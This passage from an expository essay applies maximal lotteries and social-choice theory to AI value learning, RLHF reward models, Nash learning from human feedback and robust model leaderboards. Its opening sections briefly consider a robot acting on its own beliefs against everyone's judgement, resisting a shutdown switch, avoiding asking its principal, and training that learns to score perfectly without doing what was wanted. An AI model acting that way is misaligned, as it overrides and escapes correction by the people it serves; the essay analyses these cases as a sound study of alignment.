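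*Policy Alignment*, another forum post, argues for Ann's. A helper should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_s P_{\text{Ann}}\big(s\mid \text{Bob does } a \text{ when he has evidence } e\big)\;U_{\text{Ann}}(s),$$

where $s$ ranges over complete descriptions of the world. One reason is that behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from values. If Ann never prepares for hail, she may think it unlikely or may not care what it does to her garden, and all her choices could be the same in both cases. The formula needs only the combination of the two. Another reason is safety. Suppose a plan looks excellent to the robot and terrible to everyone else, and there is no time to find out who is right. A robot that optimises human values by its own beliefs carries out the plan, while one that follows the formula does not. It might also let Ann switch it off when it is sure that she is wrong,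 if she wants a robot that always obeys the switch.

A commenter objected that a robot that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if it couldn't explain how it knew. The reply was that Ann judges the policy rather than the single purchase. She will want the robot to act on its beliefs about lottery tickets if she trusts them, and otherwise has good reason to want it to leave her money alone. This is persuasive when nobody has checked the robot's beliefs, but Ann loses out if the robot is reliable and she hasn't noticed. Another commenter proposed a compromise, in which the robot uses its own beliefs but asks whenever its choice differs too much from what she would approve. That seems the most practical of these options, though a maximal-lottery agent would have to be required to ask, because a small annoyance can easily deter it from asking.

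### What counts as evidence

A commenter on *Maximal lotteries for value learning* raised a more basic objection. Bob's rule requires him to learn from Ann's behaviour but doesn't specify which actions are evidence for which utility function. The theorem takes the probabilities $q_i$ as given. In reality Bob would have to interpret everything Ann does, and a correct account of how to do that would already solve much of the problem. The robot can't be relied on to work this out later, because if training leaves this part of the objective open, it may learn to fill the gap in a way that scores perfectly in training but isn't what anyone wanted.

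In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, what a robot infers depends on how it assumes people choose their actions. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape now needs a block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone gives this action probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. If its prior for the first shape was $b$, its new probability is $2b/(1+b)$. When $b$ is below 1/3, this stays below one half, so the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does. Another robot has the same prior but assumes people choose their actions to be informative. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so it builds the first. If the person wasn't trying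 to be informative, this robot's confidence may be misplaced.

Bob could treat the interpretation as uncertain too, by giving a probability to each pair of a utility function and a model of how Ann acts on it. The theorem still holds with pairs as the voters. But some pairs predict the same behaviour. *Policy Alignment* summarises Armstrong's argument that one can attribute any values to a person by assuming the right kind of irrationality, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't seem to help. If Ann keeps buying bananas, she may like them, or she may like apples and always reach for the wrong shelf. Bob can't distinguish these two pairs by watching her, however long he watches, so he has to rely on his prior to favour one over the other.

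The objection is correct, but averaging, random dictatorship and CIRL all need the same account of evidence, so it is no reason to prefer one of them to maximal lotteries. It does mean that the theorem doesn't show how to learn what Ann wants. The Minecraft assistant could use a model of human builders because the researchers knew which house each builder was aiming for, but nobody has a comparable record of what Ann really wants. The commenter thought the rule might still be useful once there is a robust account of evidence and the right utility function is roughly among the candidates.

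## Training and comparing language models with maximal lotteries

In most of the examples so far, the voters were guesses about a single person. When a developer trains a language model on human feedback, the voters are annotators who choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong, so the arguments about fairness that mattered little for Ann are important here. The options are the possible responses to a prompt. A language model draws its response at random from a probability distribution, so a trained model already is a lottery for every prompt, and the developer has to decide which lottery to aim for.

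A language model already chooses its answers by lottery before it is trained on any feedback. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that has only learned to continue existing text to random dictatorship, because it answers roughly as a randomly drawn author would. Authors who wrote more are more likely to be drawn, and nobody chose this weighting for its fairness.

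### Reward models rank responses by Borda score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to the annotators' choices, giving each response $y$ a number $r(y)$. They then train the language model to write responses with high rewards. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards as the utilities and $\eta=1$. If annotators disagree in ways that this model cannot represent, no reward function fits their choices exactly, and the best fit is a compromise between them.

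Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that this compromise is Borda's rule. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw responses for comparison. With unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, the fitting error is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means that for every $y$

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

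The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in 1929 for the results of tournaments.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the consequences with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Each entry below counts the people who prefer the colour in the row to the colour in the column:

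| | Red | Green | Blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five put blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the highest Borda score. If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

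Training magnifies this error. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward of $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution is from a reference model's. The best policy then gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$. If the reference model names red and blue equally often and $\tau=0.1$, a reward gap of 0.31 makes red about 21 times as likely as blue.

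There is some case for red. Nobody ranks it last, and if first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0, red averages 1.4 against blue's 1.2. But the only sign that red's two supporters feel more strongly is that they rank green between red and blue, and green is on the list only because somebody sampled it. If $g$ is the share of green among the sampled responses, red's Borda score exceeds blue's by $0.5g-0.1$. So if green makes up less than a fifth of the sample, a reward model trained on the same five people's preferences ranks blue first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, count this dependence on the sample among the main weaknesses of reward models.

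How the data are processed can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with a single majority label because they regard disagreement as noise. The reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests and red wins one, so blue comes first.

In practice a reward model cannot give every response an independent score, since it has to score responses that no annotator has seen. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of the text. Unlike Borda's rule, a fitted reward of this kind can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

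### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed a method that does without a reward model. It is Bob's contest with Carl, played by language models:

1. Train a preference model. It takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start from a language model that they ask which answer is better, then correct it with human comparisons.
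2. Define a game between policies. If $\pi$ writes $y$ and $\pi'$ writes $y'$, the payoff to $\pi$ is $P(\pi\succ\pi')$, the average of $P(y\succ y')$ over both draws and over prompts. The goal is the policy that maximises its lowest payoff against any $\pi'$, which is a Nash equilibrium strategy.
3. Approach the equilibrium by self-play. The current model writes one response and an opponent writes another. The preference model's estimate serves as the reward for the next update.
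4. Penalise both players for moving away from the reference model.

Nash-EMA trains the model against an opponent whose parameters are a running average of the model's past parameters, much as in fictitious play. Nash-MD uses a blend of the current model and the reference model as the opponent. Munos and colleagues prove that the final policy of Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game in the simple case where every response has its own adjustable probability. With many older methods, only the average over all past policies converges, and storing those policies takes a lot of memory when each has billions of parameters.

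Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no separate opponent. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward for each is its average probability of beating the others. In the colour example, suppose the model starts by naming each colour a third of the time. Red then gets a higher reward than blue, as it would from a reward model, and green gets the lowest. Training therefore makes green rarer. Once green's share falls below a fifth, blue gets a higher reward than red, and the model moves to blue. A reward model fitted to the original sample would have kept favouring red.

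For a single prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, because win rates and margins give the same equilibria when used as payoffs, as long as a tie counts as half a win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that the treatment of ties matters. If only strict preferences counted in the fruit shop, Bob would buy the basket one time in seven, because even a draw against a rival with the same basket would count as a loss. When annotators have no preference but must choose, choosing at random gives each response half the wins on average, which has the same effect as counting ties as half-wins. If they tend to pick whichever response comes first, developers have to shuffle the order.

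The penalty moves the solution away from the maximal lottery. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the condition that the unique equilibrium of the penalised game satisfies, here written in terms of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

For the five people above, and a reference model that names each colour equally often, it gives these probabilities:

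| Penalty $\tau$ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.43 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% |

Under a strong penalty the model stays close to the reference, so $P(y\succ\pi^*)$ is nearly the Borda score of $y$ against the reference model's responses, and red comes out ahead again. Developers who use Nash learning to respect majorities therefore need a fairly weak penalty, at least where majority rule and Borda's rule disagree. (The penalised method does keep its guarantee on distortion, relative to policies that stay equally close to the reference model.)

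### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They trained one copy with RLHF and one with SPO, and used a third copy as the reward model. Each training set had 2,048 synthetic comparisons. For each one, they drew two colours and one simulated person at random and recorded which colour that person ranked higher. The prompt always asked for the model's favourite colour.

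| Simulated population | After RLHF | After SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same five people without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| One each of red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

The outcomes match the theory. Under RLHF, adding green as a third option changed the answer from blue to red, although nobody's preference between those two had changed. When preferences formed a cycle, all three Borda scores were equal, so RLHF converged on whichever colour happened to get a slightly higher reward.

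Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the second row as evidence that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. But their third population would have given the opposite result, because removing blue breaks the cycle and the maximal lottery then picks red with certainty. The rule satisfies the condition only in the weaker senses described earlier.

This test shows very little about real training because it was so small. It used two nearly identical prompts, one-word answers and simulated people with exact rankings. The SPO copy received the true percentages from the data set, so it never had to learn a preference model. Training did not penalise moving away from the reference model, and a tenth of each batch consisted of colour words drawn uniformly, which ensured that all three colours kept appearing. The experiment confirms that self-play can find an equilibrium that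 can also be worked out by hand, but it did not test whether self-play still finds one when the options are all possible paragraphs and the preference model makes mistakes.

Two earlier studies used real preference data, consisting of human judgements about which of two summaries is better. Munos and colleagues found that preference models matched human ratings more often than reward models did, and that Nash-MD produced better summaries than their RLHF baseline. In 2024 Calandriello and colleagues found that a related self-play method, Online IPO, also did better than RLHF. These results are encouraging, but in both studies another language model, PaLM 2, judged the final summaries, and the measure was the win rate in pairwise comparisons, which is what Nash learning trains for. People also probably agree more about summaries than about politics or religion, so summarisation is a weak test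 of how the methods handle disagreement.

### Whether the trained model reflects the spread of opinion

One argument for Nash learning is that it preserves a variety of answers. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of people, each with one strong preference and otherwise indifferent. The first prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$. If the groups' shares of the population are 32%, 34% and 34%, training on a reward model leads to always choosing $y_1$. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, it leads to always choosing $y_2$. The Nash solution barely changes, with the probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ going from 34%, 34% and 32% to 33%, 33% and 34%.

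These probabilities don't represent the groups proportionally, although they appear to. When the first group shrinks from 34% to 32%, the response it favours, $y_2$, becomes slightly more likely. As in the robot's three-option cycle, each response's probability depends on which other responses it is needed to beat.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that Nash learning without a penalty mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others by majority, as in a cycle. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers to a political question, the trained model therefore gives that answer every time, rather than 60% of the time.

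*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) examines this gap under the name "preference matching", in which the model's probabilities reflect the diversity of people's preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward is always a Condorcet winner, so the Nash solution puts all its probability on that response even when its lead is tiny. The paper proves that, within its framework, developers cannot fix this by computing different payoffs from the pairwise preferences. A slightly modified form of RLHF does achieve matching if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Nash learning is therefore unsuitable for a developer who wants answers in proportion to opinion, though it may suit one who wants the majority's answer.

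How often the model would mix depends on how often preferences are cyclic. Liu and colleagues prove that some reward function can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. (The colour example has no cycle, so there are rewards that rank blue over red over green, but the standard fit doesn't find them.) They also prove that, when at least three annotators rank $n$ responses at random, the probability of a cycle among the responses approaches 1 very quickly as $n$ grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ with three annotators and almost like $1/n$ with very many.

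These theorems assume that the annotators' rankings come from a distribution spread fairly evenly over the possible rankings. Real annotators mostly agree that a clear answer is better than a garbled one, and such agreement makes cycles less likely. Cycles are also less likely when there are fewer responses. If three annotators rank three responses at random, a cycle arises in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 5.6%.

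Comparisons of whole AI systems suggest that cycles are uncommon among the best options. Lanctot and colleagues treated 54 Atari games as voters that rank eight game-playing agents by score. No two games produced the same ranking, yet one agent, Rainbow, was a Condorcet winner. To rank 25 language models on eight tasks, they repeatedly computed a maximal lottery and removed the winners. Each of the first six rounds had a single winner, starting with GPT-4. In the seventh, the lottery mixed two models, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. Cycles may be more common among possible responses to one prompt, which are far more numerous than these systems and can be much closer in quality. None of these studies counted cycles in the preferences of real annotators.

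A different criticism, from Horwitz and colleagues, is that Nash learning maximises an average win rate and ignores how the wins are distributed. Suppose one response beats each of the opponent's responses with probability 60%, and another always beats 60% of them and always loses to the rest. The two have the same average. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to the bad cases, and prove that self-play still finds an equilibrium. In their experiments, this improved safety results without a statistically significant drop in the ordinary win rate. But the inputs are still win probabilities, so a response that loses every comparison scores zero whether it is clumsy or dangerous. The measure can detect harm only if the comparisons or the groups of annotators separate it from other faults.

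### Comparing models when users differ

The LMArena leaderboard ranks language models using pairwise comparisons. Visitors to the website write a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so the ranking has that method's faults. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with Elo ratings, which use the same formula in different units. Player A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the data contain ten copies of B, the ratings predict that A beats C only 63% of the time.

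A maximal lottery over the models avoids this, but it can change suddenly with the mix of users. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* illustrates the problem with three models and two groups. Among English-speaking users, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Among Spanish-speaking users, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. Every margin is 0.6, which means that the winner gets 80% of the votes. The maximal lottery for the whole population depends on the share of English speakers:

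| English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As the share of English speakers rises from 49% to 51%, model 3's probability falls from nearly half to zero, because the cycle ends when English speakers become the majority. The smooth response of equilibria to population changes, which Munos and colleagues' example seemed to show, holds only while the cycle lasts.

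The paper's alternative is the robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a set $W$ of plausible mixes. If group $k$ has margin matrix $M^{(k)}$ and share $w_k$, the robust lottery solves

$$\max_p\ \min_{w\in W}\ \min_q\ p^{\mathsf T}M(w)\,q,\qquad M(w)=\sum_k w_k M^{(k)}.$$

The set $W$ contains every mix reachable from the observed shares by moving at most a fraction $\rho$ of the population between groups. With $\rho=0$ the rule is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with $\rho=1$ the set contains every possible mix, so the rule protects whichever group fares worst. The problem is still a linear program, and it can include limits on, for example, the average cost of running the models.

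With $\rho=1$, the robust lottery in the two-language example picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. Its win rate against the most damaging opponent is the same in both groups:

| Lottery | Lowest win rate, English | Lowest win rate, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 for certain | 50% | 20% |
| Each model with probability 1/3 | 30% | 50% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

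The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3, which beats model 1 among Spanish speakers. No lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50%, since the opponent could use the same lottery.

The paper applies the rule to 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models from April to July 2025, grouped by the language of the prompt. About 71% were in English and the rest in Polish, Russian or Chinese. The maximal lottery picks a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery with $\rho=1$ divides the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, larger values of $\rho$ raised the win rate for the language that did worst and slightly lowered it for those that did best. The robust lottery also overfitted less. Its win rate was about two percentage points higher on the votes used to compute it than on the held-out votes, compared with about six points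 for the maximal lottery.

Part of the apparent disagreement between languages may be due to chance. Language groups disagreed most about Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Users who wrote in Chinese, Polish and Russian preferred Gemini, while English speakers preferred Claude, but the three smaller groups had cast only 5, 17 and 10 votes on that pair. Among 253 pairs, a few such reversals would appear even if language made no difference.

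The choice of $\rho$ is also mostly a value judgement. The paper derives a radius that covers sampling error in the group sizes, which is about 0.025 at 95% confidence for four languages and this many votes. Setting $\rho$ to 1 requires another reason, such as an expected change in who uses the models or a belief that small groups deserve as much protection as large ones. A service that can see which language a user writes in doesn't need a robust lottery. It can use a separate maximal lottery for each language, much as Bob looks at Ann's switch before he shops, provided that it has enough votes in each. Robust lotteries are more useful for divisions that a service can't see or shouldn't act on. The paper also tests them on HUMAINE, a collection of votes that records the annotators' ethnic group and political affiliation.

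### A robot that is unsure of its prior

The same mathematics applies to an agent with one principal and several possible priors. Each prior gives a margin matrix, and the agent can choose the lottery with the best worst-case margin across these matrices. Like the earlier compromise, this method considers only priors close to Bob's own, but it uses win rates instead of utilities, so it needs no common scale.

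Suppose Bob thinks Ann prefers apples to bananas with probability 55%, but that this estimate could be off by ten percentage points either way. Under the maximal lottery, Bob always buys apples. Under the robust lottery, he buys them 75% of the time, and if his estimate moved from 40% to 60%, his probability of buying apples would rise steadily from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at 50%. The robust lottery raises Bob's guaranteed win rate against Carl only slightly, from 45% to 46.25%, and lowers his chance of pleasing Ann from 55% to 52.5% if his estimate is right. Protecting a minority might justify that loss when choosing for a population, but when Bob is choosing for Ann, it is justified only if he has real reason to distrust his estimate.

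Robust lotteries also violate population consistency, one of the axioms best suited to a single principal. In the paper's counterexample, an even draw between two of three options is the best robust lottery for each of two sets of margin matrices. When the two sets are mixed equally, the same draw guarantees a margin of only −1/2, while a draw with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 guarantees −1/3. The worst case in the mixture differs from the worst case in each set. So even if the same robust lottery is best for Ann and for her mother, it may not be best when Bob doesn't know which of them he is shopping for.
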